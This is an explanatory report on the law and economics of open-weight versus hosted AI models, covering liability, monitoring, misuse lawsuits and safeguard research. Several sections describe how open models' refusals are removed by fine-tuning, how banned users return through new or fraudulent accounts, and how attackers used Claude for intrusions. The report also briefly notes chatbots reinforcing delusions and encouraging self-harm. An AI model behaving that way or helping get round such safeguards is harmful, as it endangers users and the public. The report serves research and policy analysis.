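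Openness could also fall and then rise without any change in the law, as it can in the economic model by Xu and colleagues. There the developer can open up again partly because it lowers its fee. Businesses then build more on its AI model, and what they learn from that work gives them a reason to stay.

In September Meta had not decided whether to publish Muse Spark 1.3, its most capable model at the time (Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). By October it had a general policy of not opening its most powerful models, "because of both safety and capabilities", according to its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang (Constantin (2026), in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*). It published Muse Spark Open three days after launching a stronger model, Muse Wonder, whose weights it kept private. Five weeks before Wang's statement,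 Zuckerberg had called it "quite dangerous" for rivals to train more advanced models and not release them, so Meta's stated views on safety are not a reliable guide to its motives.

Constantin points out that the EU's AI Act rewards this split, since its open-source exemption excludes models with systemic risk. Muse Spark Open might fall below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 training operations. It uses 42 billion parameters per token, so by the usual estimate Meta would have needed about 40 trillion training tokens to exceed that threshold. But the exemption also depends on the licence, and Meta says in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that the licence has "limited commercial terms" under which many developers can use the model for free. This implies that some developers can't use it for free, which would probably disqualify it. Even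 when the exemption applies, it saves a developer little work.

Copyright doesn't explain the split either. Larger models generally memorize more, so a company worried about memorization would publish small models and host large ones. But Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters in total, about twice as many as the largest Llama 3.1 model.

Likely damages are also small compared with Meta's other commitments. It has promised up to $27bn to Nebius, a Dutch cloud company that is one of several offering access to Muse Spark Open, according to Constantin. At the American maximum of $150,000 per work, statutory damages would reach $27bn only if courts found that Meta had infringed copyright in 180,000 eligible works.

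### Why Chinese developers publish

Alibaba and DeepSeek have published powerful models while American and European courts disagreed about whether weights can infringe copyright. Alibaba's cloud business gives it an obvious commercial reason to do so. Xu and colleagues cite an August 2026 Hugging Face count of more than 150,000 published models derived from Qwen. The people who made those models already know how to work with Qwen, which makes them likely customers.

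DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave a different explanation in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr. He said that keeping a model closed gives only temporary protection from competitors, and that open source is more a cultural practice than a commercial one. Releasing the weights also helps a little-known company earn trust abroad, because foreign customers can run the model without sending their data to China.

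Weak enforcement makes it easier to act on these motives. An American publisher that won damages against DeepSeek might struggle to collect them in China, where courts do not routinely enforce American judgments. The publisher could ask American websites to remove the weights, but their removal would do DeepSeek little harm. Alibaba has more to lose because it does business and owns assets in many countries, yet it publishes weights too. This suggests that weak enforcement is not the main reason for publishing them.

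Chinese law gives developers one reason to prefer open weights. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in China have had to control what their models produce, and many must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. A company that only publishes weights is arguably not offering such a service. But Alibaba and DeepSeek both run chatbots in China, so they have to meet these requirements whether or not they publish weights.

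American export controls on chips may have done more to encourage open release. Chinese companies have too few advanced chips to serve large numbers of foreign users, but people who download a model supply their own hardware. The controls are a legal influence, but they work by making hosting more expensive rather than through liability.

Most open developers do not set strict terms of use, though they probably would if fear of misuse claims were important, because such terms would let them blame users who broke the rules. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, of which nearly 650,000 had a licence. Ordinary open-source licences covered 61.5% of those, and licences that forbid harmful uses covered 12.1%. Tencent, MiniMax and some DeepSeek releases used such restrictions, while Qwen did not.

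Restrictions are also hard to enforce. McDuff and colleagues call the tools for checking compliance "severely lacking", and Meta acknowledges that it cannot see the inputs or outputs of models that others have downloaded. A developer may still include restrictions because they are easy to add and could help in court.

China's draft export controls would be a better test. If the final rules require permission to publish restricted models but not to host them for foreigners, and Alibaba then hosts its best models while still publishing the unrestricted ones, the law will be the most likely explanation.

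### Where the law made a difference

| Release | Best explanation other than law | Evidence of legal influence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 vision models | Pressure on European regulators, itself a reaction to the law | Strong, but only on where Meta released them |
| HunyuanVideo | None obvious | Strong, though Tencent gave no reason |
| Stable Audio Open | Goodwill among musicians | Fairly strong, on the choice of training data |
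| MusicLM | Google's general reluctance to publish weights in 2023 | Ambiguous |
| GPT-3 | Revenue and control of misuse | None |
| gpt-oss | Competition, especially from China | None on the decision to publish; ambiguous on the training data |
| Muse | Competition with closed rivals, then demand for open models | None |
| Qwen and DeepSeek | Cloud revenue, reputation and a shortage of chips | Little from liability; some from American chip controls |

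Where the law had a visible effect, it usually led developers to change the terms of an open release, such as the countries covered or the data used, rather than switch to hosting. Developers can make such changes cheaply, whereas switching between hosting and open weights affects their whole business. Stability's position suggests that smaller companies may be more sensitive to legal risk. In 2024 it was short of money, and Getty and a group of artists were already suing it, so a music industry lawsuit could have threatened its survival. No single copyright claim poses that threat to Meta or Google.

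## How monitoring creates knowledge, evidence and duties

A host that monitors conversations can learn that a particular user is planning to hurt someone. Liability often depends on what a defendant knew, so this knowledge can increase the host's legal exposure. Monitoring also creates records that claimants can use in court, and it may create duties to people the host has never dealt with.

### What counts as knowing

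American law distinguishes several degrees of knowledge:

- **Actual knowledge:** the company is aware of a fact. The law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in their work.
- **Reason to know:** the company has information from which a reasonable person would infer the fact, even if nobody there has done so.
- **Wilful blindness:** the company believes a fact is probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it.

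Courts usually treat wilful blindness the same as actual knowledge. The US Supreme Court set out the test for wilful blindness in a 2011 patent case about deep fryers. A manufacturer had copied a rival's fryer, then asked a lawyer to check the design for patent problems without telling him it was copied. Carelessness alone would not have met the test.

The phrase "should have known" goes further, because it can cover facts a company would have learned only by investigating. The Senate bill on hacking by AI agents uses this phrase for developers, so a developer could not escape liability under it just by not testing its agent.

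### One conversation, step by step

Suppose a user tells a hosted chatbot over several evenings that he plans to burn down his former employer's warehouse while the night staff are inside. He asks how to disable the sprinklers.

| What happens | What the developer knows | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| The server logs the chat | Nothing yet, though it holds the evidence | It must keep the log once it expects a lawsuit |
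| Software flags the chat | It arguably has reason to know of the threat | A jury may expect somebody to read the chat |
| An employee reads it | It has actual knowledge of what the user wrote | A duty to protect the night staff, if a court recognises one |
| The company does nothing | The same | If there was a duty, a probable breach and perhaps punitive damages |
| The company bans the user | The same, but it loses sight of what he does next | Claimants may argue that a ban was not enough |
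| The company tells the police | The same | It has probably met any duty, but the user may complain about privacy |

Courts have not settled whether a company knows what only its software has detected. In a 2021 case, Google's software had matched a customer's email attachments to known images of child sexual abuse, but no employee had opened them. A federal appeals court held that the police needed a warrant to open the files, because the police would learn more from them than Google had. The case shows that human review can have legal consequences that an automated flag does not, although it concerned privacy rather than liability.

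If the same man runs an open model at home, its developer has no log, flag or employee's note. The developer may know from its own tests that the model explains how to disable sprinklers, which could make misuse foreseeable in general. But the victims cannot say that the developer ignored a warning about this arsonist. The police may still find the conversation on his computer, which would be evidence of what the model did but not that the developer knew about it.

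### A duty to report without a duty to search

The clearest American rule on how online companies must act on what they know concerns child sexual abuse material. A provider that has actual knowledge of an apparent offence must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children as soon as reasonably possible. A large provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report faces a fine of up to $850,000 for a first violation. The statute expressly does not require providers to monitor users or search for the material, and it protects them from most lawsuits over their reports.

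In principle, a company can avoid the duty to report by not searching. Many companies search anyway, but to very different degrees. In 2023 Google made about 1.5 million reports and Apple made 267. Their services differ, and Apple encrypts many messages so that it cannot read them, but a gap this wide suggests that a duty to report does not ensure that companies search equally hard. OpenAI made about 75,000 reports in the first half of 2025.

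The rule covers "electronic communication services" and "remote computing services", two categories that Congress wrote with email and online storage in mind. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot belongs to either. A developer that only publishes weights provides neither service, so the rule does not apply to it when people use the model on their own computers.

No comparable federal rule requires AI companies to report threats of violence. An abusive image is usually unlawful in itself, but a conversation about violence may be a plan, fiction or a joke. Companies therefore have to decide when to call the police, and courts may later review those decisions.

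### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. According to one lawsuit described in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), the company's automated systems had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". She opened a second account, which OpenAI says it did not know about until after the shooting.

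Seven families sued OpenAI in April, and 30 more people sued in September. They allege that its investigators judged the threat credible and recommended telling the Canadian police, but that its public relations side overruled them. OpenAI denies that public relations played any part in the decision. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia has also sued, seeking damages and an order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026).

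The victims accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter. Under California law, aiding and abetting generally requires actual knowledge of the wrong being committed, so the review in June 2025 is the victims' most important evidence. That evidence is weakened because the review concerned an account that OpenAI closed long before the attack. For the second account, the victims may have to argue that the company had reason to know, or should have known, that a banned user had returned.

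OpenAI argues that the law did not require it to tell the police. It filed this argument weeks before the unredacted text became public on 7 December, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). The company says it does not have a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn". In 1976, California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. The legislature later limited therapists' liability to threats against reasonably identifiable victims.

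The comparison between OpenAI and a therapist helps both sides. A therapist has professional training and a relationship with each patient, while OpenAI has never met its vast number of users. But the victims allege that trained investigators at OpenAI had read the conversations and reached a judgment. A court could impose a narrow duty that begins at that point, without making the company responsible for every chat on its servers. This rule would be fair to victims, but a host could avoid the duty by employing fewer investigators.

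Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, reports that OpenAI has also asked the court to send the cases to British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. Moving the cases could reduce OpenAI's exposure even if it loses, since Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering.

The chat records could help either side. According to OpenAI figures reported in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. This is good evidence that the safeguards often worked. The victims can answer that the company should have noticed a user who triggered so many refusals.

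OpenAI tried to keep the conversations sealed, but on 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered most of the disputed material made public. She allowed only narrow redactions, including for advice on making weapons, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had relied partly on the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what providers may disclose about users' messages, but the judge found that it had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. The Act covers the same two categories of service as the child abuse reporting rule, so if a court ruled that ChatGPT belongs to neither, OpenAI would lose a privacy argument but could also be freed from that reporting duty.

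In a lawsuit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument would be harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI's monitoring had found the user.

### Raine and the state lawsuits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His father found the chats on Adam's phone, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint alleges that the company's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, yet nobody ended the conversations or alerted his family. The phone alone could have shown what ChatGPT said, but the alleged flags would also show that OpenAI's own system had detected the danger.

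Ramakrishnan notes that the complaint also alleges that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o before its launch. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for risks to users' mental health, and that the model had passed. Claimants can therefore use internal objections to a launch as evidence, while developers can cite their test results in defense.

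In October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI separately in their own state courts under consumer protection laws. They allege that the company misled people about ChatGPT's safety and failed to disclose known risks, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). For such claims, a state does not usually have to prove that OpenAI owed a duty to a particular victim. It can compare what the company told the public with what the company knew.

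Totals across many users may therefore matter more to the states than any single chat. If an internal report showed that ChatGPT reinforced the delusions of thousands of users a week, it would contradict advertising that called the product safe. A company that had never counted such cases would have no such report. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the same approach won $942m from Meta.

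An open-weight developer can also make misleading claims about safety, and a state could use the developer's test results against it, though the developer would have no count of harmful conversations for the state to find.

### The New York Times and 20 million conversations

A host may have to keep and hand over conversations even when nobody suspects its users of wrongdoing. In its copyright case against OpenAI, the New York Times wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced its articles. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI normally erased chats within 30 days of users deleting them, so the order overrode a promise to its users. Some of them tried to intervene but failed. The obligation to keep new chats ended that September.

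The newspaper and its fellow claimants then disagreed with OpenAI over how many chats they could examine. They first asked for 120 million, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million. OpenAI later objected to handing over the whole sample and proposed to search it for relevant conversations instead. In November 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million after removing details that identified users. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026.

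OpenAI argued that 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case, which implies that up to 2,000 of them did. Those could be valuable evidence about how the model behaves in ordinary use. The claimants also needed the rest of the sample to calculate how common copying was. The judges thought that removing identifying details and imposing a confidentiality order gave users enough protection. These measures are less reassuring for someone who described an unusual illness, a small town and a divorce, because the story itself may identify the person.

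The preservation order did not affect business customers with a zero data retention agreement, since OpenAI kept no logs of their chats. A host that stores less has less to hand over, but it must decide to store less before a dispute arises, because courts can penalize a company for deleting relevant records once it expects a lawsuit. A developer that publishes weights never receives users' conversations, so it faces neither the cost of storing them nor its users' anger when a court demands them.

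### The incentive not to investigate

Ramakrishnan argues that lawsuits discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own models. A developer that studies a risk creates evidence that its model can cause the harm and that it knew this, which can lead to punitive damages. The developer can cite the study as proof of care, but a claimant's lawyer will look for admissions in it.

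This happens with other dangerous products too, and fear of bad publicity would discourage some research even without lawsuits. Ramakrishnan considers the problem worse for AI because regulators require the makers of many other products to test them and report hazards, and because outsiders know far less about frontier models than the companies do. If those companies stop investigating whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, few other people can find out.

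He somewhat overstates the lack of regulation, because the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 include duties to assess severe risks. But neither law requires a company to find out how often its chatbot encourages lonely teenagers to harm themselves, and claimants are now suing over that kind of harm.

Even under strict liability, proof that a company knew of a danger would increase what juries award, and evidence that the model caused an injury would become more damaging because the claimant would no longer need to prove carelessness. Legislatures could abolish punitive damages, but Ramakrishnan thinks this would weaken the incentive to take care.

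Suppose a hosted chatbot contributes to 10 serious injuries a year, and a $1m monitoring programme would prevent six of them. The programme's records would also help the other four victims prove their claims.

| Developer's choice | Injuries | Chance that a claim succeeds | Average award | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host without monitoring | 10 | 10% | $5m | $5m |
| Host with monitoring | 4 | 40% | $8m | $13.8m, including the programme |
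| Host without monitoring, if courts call that careless | 10 | 50% | $5m | $25m |
| Publish the weights | 15 | 5% | $5m | $3.75m |

Monitoring prevents most of the injuries but nearly triples the host's cost. Publishing the weights leads to the most injuries and costs the developer least.

### Whether failing to look is careless

Courts could still hold a developer liable for failing to monitor. In a 1932 precedent, Judge Learned Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather warnings. Not knowing the forecast did not excuse the owners, even though few other tugs had radios for that purpose.

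Van der Merwe and colleagues reason similarly about a company that releases a model without carefully evaluating how people could misuse it or adding reasonably effective safeguards. They think the company could plausibly be liable under existing law if a criminal then uses the model to create a destructive computer worm. In the example above, monitoring becomes cheaper for a host once more than about 28% of claims against an unmonitored service succeed.

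Developers' defences suggest that they do not consider ignorance a safe strategy. In the cases Ramakrishnan examined about dangerous model behaviour, no developer argued that it could not have predicted or prevented the behaviour. Each claimed to have taken reasonable precautions, which is hard to prove without records. OpenAI's defence in the Florida State case shows that ignorance can still help a developer when the claim concerns one user's secret plan.

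The reply is most convincing for tests before release, which a developer can run whether it hosts the model or publishes it. It is weaker for monitoring after release, because a court can ask why a host did not read its flagged conversations but cannot reasonably ask why an open-weight developer did not read chats on a stranger's laptop. A strict duty to monitor could therefore persuade some hosts to publish their weights instead. The victims' best response would be to argue that publishing the weights was itself careless.

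The argument that open release amounts to wilful blindness would seldom succeed, because most developers that publish weights do not suspect any particular person of a crime. An internal email recommending publication "so that we never have to know" would make the argument much stronger.

### Possible cures

A law could require hosts to monitor for certain dangers, so that they gained nothing by choosing not to. But the US Constitution restricts searches by the government. If a law compelled companies to search private conversations, courts might treat the companies as the government's agents, and defendants could then try to exclude the evidence from their trials. This is one reason the child abuse rule leaves searching voluntary. Compulsory monitoring would also end arrangements such as zero data retention.

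A duty to report threats would be easier to justify once an employee has read them, but the threshold for reporting matters a great deal. Suppose 100 of a service's 100 million users are planning an attack. Software that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one innocent user in 1,000 would produce 90 correct warnings and about 100,000 false ones. If the law punished every failure to report, companies would send all of these warnings to the police. OpenAI's published standard, an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", is a more sensible threshold, though someone has to review the flags to apply it.

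Protected reporting would let companies disclose problems without giving claimants an admission to use against them. Congress created this kind of protection for hospitals in 2005. When a hospital reports a medical error to a patient safety organisation, the patient's lawyers normally cannot use the report, but they can still obtain the medical records. An AI version could protect a developer's analysis of why its model failed while leaving the original conversations available to the injured person. This seems the most promising remedy because it encourages candour without hiding what happened.

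Safe harbours would limit liability for companies that meet certain conditions. Early internet law shows both their appeal and their danger. In 1991 a court held that the online service CompuServe was not liable for a defamatory newsletter that it had not reviewed. Four years later another court held that its rival Prodigy could be liable for a user's post, partly because Prodigy policed its message boards. Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 partly so that moderating would not expose companies to liability, but the law gave much the same protection to companies that did not moderate.

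An AI safe harbour should therefore protect only hosts that monitor, review serious flags and act on them. Even then, it would have to be generous to change the host's calculation. In the invented example, suppose it ruled out punitive damages, so that the average award fell back to $5m, and halved the chance of a successful claim to 20%. Monitoring would then cost the host $5m, the same as not monitoring. The host's saving would come from the four people still injured each year, whose total expected compensation would fall from $12.8m to $4m.

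Ramakrishnan suggests penalties instead of protection. A developer that loses a lawsuit could owe extra damages if it had not taken reasonable measures to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired credible outsiders to look for such risks. After a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable for not having hired them. He doubts that these penalties would fully counteract the incentives that liability creates, so he wants the law to require developers to investigate and to give independent bodies the power to check. Those bodies could examine a hosted model's flags and incident records throughout its life, but they would have to do most of their work on an open model before the developer published the weights.

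## What each kind of release allows against misuse

A developer that publishes weights gives up the controls that a host keeps, so it has to do almost all its protective work before release. After that, it relies on licence terms, other companies that run the model, and safeguards that users can switch off.

### Before release, during use and after a failure

| Stage | Hosted model | Open weights |
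|---|---|---|
| Before release | Filter the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, and test it | The same, but the tests must cover versions that other people could make |
| During use | Check customers' identities, filter requests and answers, compare accounts, ban users | Licence terms, and filters that users may keep or discard |
| After a failure | Change the model or its filters for everyone, often within a day | Publish a corrected version and ask users to switch |

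A host's safeguards work in layers. Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals make 1,000 attempts to get dangerous help from a hosted model. The model refuses 80% of them, a filter catches 70% of the rest, and staff ban half of the remaining users in time. The number of attempts that succeed is

1,000 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 30

The true number would probably be higher, because someone who can word a request to get past the refusals is also more likely to get past the filter.

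With open weights, the only safeguards certain to be there at the start are the refusals trained into the model, and people can remove those. Most criminals do not need the skill to do this themselves because, as Tse and colleagues point out, one skilled team can republish an altered copy that anyone can download. Casper and colleagues report that people have altered thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards, and that altered open image models are now the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

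Tse and colleagues think it is still worth publishing a filter alongside open weights, because the filter prevents accidental misuse, deters unsophisticated users and gives companies that build on the model a starting point.

The difficulty for hosts is telling misuse from ordinary work. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, give the example of a customer who asks a model to look for flaws in software. The request looks the same whether it comes from a criminal or a security engineer, so a filter will either block both or let the model help both.

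### What threat reports show

Anthropic and OpenAI publish reports on misuse they find. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it unless they paid. That November it described a group it believed was working for the Chinese state. The group had used Claude to attack about 30 companies and government agencies, and the model did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work. Anthropic banned the accounts and warned the organisations affected, but the group had already broken into a few of them. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusive users since February 2024.

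These reports are good evidence that hosts catch some serious misuse, even by capable attackers. But nobody can work out from the reports what share of misuse the hosts catch. That share is

detection rate = cases found ÷ (cases found + cases missed)

and the companies do not know the number missed. Forty networks could be 80% of 50 or 1% of 4,000. If a company reports twice as many cases next year, misuse may have doubled, or its investigators may have improved.

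A host could estimate its detection rate by paying testers to pose as criminals. If it caught 60 of 100 test accounts, it would probably miss at least 40% of real misuse, since real criminals have more reason to hide than testers do. An outside auditor could publish the result without revealing how the detection works.

Even when a host finds misuse, a ban may not end it, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second ChatGPT account showed. In February 2026 Anthropic said three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models. The same month OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user's later requests suggested the campaign had gone ahead.

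Nobody can produce comparable misuse reports about models that people run on their own computers. Counting published cases of misuse therefore makes open models look safer than they are.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

The most durable protection for open weights so far is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has less dangerous knowledge to extract. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on all the data and removed biology documents that might help someone make a weapon from the data for others.

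The filter began with a list of suspicious terms, such as "pathogen". In the strictest version, the team dropped every document that contained at least two of them, about 8% of the main training data. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored those it judged harmless. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

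The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on text related to biological threats. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 training steps (small updates to the weights) on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

The result is impressive, but the attacks were modest. Each took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, or about $100 at the $3 per processor-hour assumed in the study of memorized books. A government or a well-funded criminal group could spend 10,000 times as much. The models were also small, and the test of their knowledge used multiple-choice questions about related but harmless facts.

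Filtering does not help much when a user supplies the missing information, for instance by connecting the model to web search. The filtered models could still use dangerous material that was given to them. This can be an advantage for a host, which could give only approved customers access to a database of sensitive research.

Weaker filtering may achieve nothing. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets before training gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model trained without that reduction, and found no substantial difference in biology. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best when it removes a whole scientific field, and less well for niche topics or for tendencies such as toxicity. It is unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, because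 attacking software and defending it require much of the same knowledge.

An open-weight developer that skipped filtering would find it hard to argue that it had taken reasonable care over biological weapons, but the same omission would give the victim of a cyberattack a much weaker argument against the developer.

### Making safeguards harder to remove

Developers can also train a finished model to make its safeguards harder to remove. So far this has worked poorly. O'Brien and colleagues found that attackers could consistently undo existing methods with several hundred steps of further training or fewer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still reports that the best methods of making a model forget dangerous knowledge withstand at most several hundred steps. According to two later studies that O'Brien and colleagues cite, one prominent method, TAR, resisted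 attacks poorly and made models less fluent.

Claims about such methods are also hard to compare, because each research team chooses its own attacks and measure of success. *TamperBench* (2026) introduces a common test that applies nine attacks to 21 open-weight models, some with added defences. A court or regulator would need a test like this to judge whether a developer had used the best available protection.

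Combining defences helps to some extent. O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking to filtered models, training them so that harmful material disrupts their internal processing. This made it harder for the models to use dangerous information from a document they were given, which filtering alone could not do. But no combination withstood every attack the team tried.

A newer idea is to confine certain abilities to a separate part of the model during training and leave that part out of the published weights. The developer could still host the full model. According to Tse and colleagues, researchers have demonstrated this only at small scale.

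The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies a gap in the evidence on how well all these techniques work in the real world. Laboratory tests cover attacks that researchers thought of, but a published model has to withstand whatever people try for as long as copies exist.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

Because safeguards may fail, a developer planning to publish weights also needs to know how dangerous the model would be without its safeguards. Earlier open releases typically came with tests of whether the released version refused harmful requests, but such tests reveal little about altered versions. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company tried to make the larger of the two models as dangerous as a determined attacker could.

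The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good data and a computing budget of at least $1m, but without the means to train a model like gpt-oss-120b from scratch. They trained copies of gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing and to do as well as possible at either biology or hacking. Then they compared these copies with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" level of danger. In biology, "High" means that a model can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. They also compared the copies with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

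- **Biology:** The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On outside tests it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1.
- **Hacking:** The extra training made little difference, and the altered model scored below o3. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered version of gpt-oss did not reach the High capability level. Another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests. Both findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

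These tests have errors in both directions. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same harmful training, so they underestimated those models and overstated how much gpt-oss added. But they also used small datasets and simple tools, so a better-equipped attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

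Tse and colleagues now recommend worst-case testing as a necessary step before any open release of a frontier model. They also want developers to repeat the tests after material changes to the model's training data, tools or release method. This standard is sensible for large companies. A university could hardly afford a $1m attack on its own model, but a government institute could run the test for it.

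### Why licence terms rarely stop misuse

Once the weights are public, the developer's only direct control over how strangers use them is the licence, and many licences contain no terms against misuse. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Only 21.2% had an acceptable-use policy, while 61.4% had permissive open-source licences.

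Where restrictions exist, a developer faces several obstacles to enforcing them even if it discovers a violation:

- **Ownership:** A licence normally gives permission to use something that the licensor owns. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that model weights are probably not protected by copyright, so there may be nothing to license. Weights could thus contain copies of other people's novels without belonging to the developer in the same sense.
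- **Agreement:** The developer could sue for breach of contract instead, but a contract binds only the people who made it. Someone who downloads an altered copy from a stranger may never have accepted the original terms. American courts are also sceptical of terms that a website merely links to.
- **Conflicting documents:** Alibaba publishes most Qwen models under the Apache 2.0 licence but also has a separate usage policy, which neither the licence nor the model's own page mentions. Chae and colleagues think that the broad rights in such a licence often override the restrictions.

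Henderson and Lemley wrote in December 2024 that no developer had yet gone to court to enforce its terms of use, despite obvious opportunities. For example, Stable Diffusion's terms prohibit creating nonconsensual intimate images, and many people had used it to do so, but the lawsuit against "nudify" sites came from San Francisco's city attorney.

A host's terms of use may be just as doubtful in court as an open-weights license, but the host can enforce them without a court by closing the user's account. This is the main reason terms of use work for hosted models, and they lose most of their force when the developer gives up that power by releasing the weights.

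Henderson and Lemley do not object to such terms being weak, since companies also use them to obstruct research and competition. They would prefer that legislatures decide which uses of AI to forbid. A criminal law would solve the problems of ownership and agreement, because it applies to people who have never accepted it, but the police would still have to find the offender.

### Marginal risk and the narrowing gap

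None of these protections would reliably contain a dangerous open model, so the argument for publishing one usually rests on marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing it:

1. Describe the threat and who would carry it out.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Identify the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
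5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They found that six of seven earlier studies of misuse had skipped or only partly completed some of these steps. The studies may have been right, but on their own they did not show that open models had made society less safe.

Kapoor and colleagues then assessed the marginal risk of open models in two cases. They judged it low for finding flaws in software, because attackers already had automated tools, defenders could use the same models, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open ones. They found a considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people, because anyone could adapt an open image model to depict a particular person and run it on a laptop or even a phone, whereas hosts could enforce limits on their own models.

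The conclusion about software flaws dates from February 2024 and rested on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. That assumption now looks doubtful. In April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) recorded some of the largest jumps in AI hacking ability it has measured, from two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

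Open models are also catching up with closed ones in hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts their lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The estimate comes mainly from GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.AI released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, it matched closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released just under seven months earlier. A year before, in OpenAI's own simulations, gpt-oss could not complete even an easy attack without hints.

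AISI's tests also suggest that attackers would save money by using open models, and that safeguards would barely slow them. One run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in a later British and American government test, Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading American models. It also helped to develop attacks without refusing.

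For AI in general, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the gap at four to eight months, while Bengio and colleagues put it at about a year, based on a broad 2025 index. By any of these figures, a developer that publishes the new leading open model may give criminals abilities they could previously get only from a host.

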